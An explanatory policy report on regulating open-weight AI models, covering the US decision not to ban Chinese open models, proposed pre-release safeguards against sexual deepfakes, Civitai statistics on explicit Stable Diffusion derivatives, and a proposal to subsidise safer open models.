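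The government chose not to impose a general ban. On 4 August, the White House showed companies a framework for voluntary testing before release. According to Xinhua's *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026), the framework covered the most capable closed American models but left out American open-weight models, though officials could include them later if they became capable enough. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) reports that, by mid-October, the government had not added any Chinese developer of open models to the trade blacklist over claims that it had copied American models. It describes narrower measures, such as limits on government purchases.

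A ban on Chinese models would probably have affected large American companies most, since they buy computing from cloud providers and have lawyers who check such rules. It would not have deleted any weights, and regulators would have had trouble applying it to derivatives because many uploaders do not record a model's parent. Cursor did not mention its Chinese base model until users discovered it. Researchers would also have lost access. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a former White House technology adviser, told Axios (*OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models*, 2026) that being cut off from all Chinese models would be a "big problem for doing research".

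### Safeguards before release

Kamachee and colleagues argue that developers should act before they publish the weights, while they can still change the model for everyone. They recommend filtering the training data, suppressing harmful abilities in ways that resist retraining, and testing whether fine-tuning brings those abilities back. They cite one suppression method that withstood up to 2,500 steps of training on explicit images. Before releasing the weights, developers could also offer the model as a hosted service and fix the problems that appear.

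Kamachee and colleagues reviewed ten popular families of open video generators and found that none of the developers described testing for sexual content after fine-tuning. Alibaba's report on its Wan 2.1 video model had one sentence on filtering such content. Wan models accounted for 62% of the explicit video models found on Civitai and an archive of it, and 41% of the rest, so they were popular for other purposes too.

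The main objection is that builders will choose a less restricted base. During the dispute over Stable Diffusion 1.5, one commenter predicted that adding restrictions would "only result in fewer people deciding to upgrade". Stability AI released the filtered version 2.0 a month later, and most builders did not adopt it.

Kamachee and colleagues present the same episode as a success for filtering. They counted models on Civitai with tags for explicit content and compared them with the site's other models. Their ratios imply the approximate totals in the third column:

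| Base model | Explicit models | Other models | Explicit models per other model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.x | 37,075 | 75,700 | 0.49 |
| Stable Diffusion 2.x | 186 | 930 | 0.20 |
| SDXL | 19,015 | 27,600 | 0.69 |

Version 2 had about 1/200 as many explicit models as version 1, but it also had about 1/80 as many models of every other kind. If builders had made equal numbers of other models from the two versions, version 2's lower ratio of explicit to other models would have reduced the number of explicit models by about 60%. Most of the difference therefore came from builders avoiding version 2 altogether, partly because of its new text encoder. The figures support the objection at least as well as they support filtering.

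SDXL also complicates the case for filtering. It produced fewer flagged images than version 2.1 when Wu and colleagues tested both, so builders probably added much of its derivatives' ability to produce explicit images. Kamachee and colleagues instead infer from the many explicit derivatives that Stability AI had gone back to training on explicit images.

Kamachee and colleagues reply that a safeguard can be worthwhile even if determined people get around it. Many of those who make sexual deepfakes are teenagers with little technical skill, who may give up if the easiest tools don't work. They compare this to online piracy, where one study found that removing pirated copies from search results raised legal sales by 11% to 14%. The comparison is imperfect because people who can't find a pirated film can buy it legally, and there is no legal way to get a fake nude of a classmate. The study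 is still good evidence that small obstacles change what casual users do.

A safeguard has to be in the weights to have this effect on derivatives. Wang and colleagues found Stable Diffusion's separate safety checker in only 45 of the 1,141 full models in their collection, and eight of those 45 came with instructions for turning it off.

The objection is strongest when many builders want what the developer has removed. Nudity has lawful uses in art and among consenting adults, and Kamachee and colleagues accept that a model needs much the same abilities for those uses as for abuse. The objection is weaker for abilities that few builders want, such as detailed knowledge of dangerous biology. It also depends on builders having another base model of similar quality. They had none when the first Stable Diffusion came out, and they could lack one again whenever a much better model appears.

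Strict measures could also sacrifice considerable benefits of open models. Mozilla cites a New Zealand broadcaster that builds speech models for Māori, a language with almost no commercial market, and East African farmers who diagnose diseased cassava plants on phones with no signal. Kamachee and colleagues, who favor safeguards, also say open models spread power more widely and make safety research easier. A ban on powerful open models would put these benefits at risk, but a precise filter would preserve most of them.

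Hedlin, who opposes a ban, wants the US government to make safer open models more competitive. The government would promise in advance to pay developers, perhaps tens of billions of dollars in all, for open-weight models that met set standards of performance and safety. It would also favor such models in its own purchasing. Paying for performance as well as safety addresses the problem Stable Diffusion 2.0 ran into, which is that safeguards spread to derivatives only if developers want to build on the model that has them.
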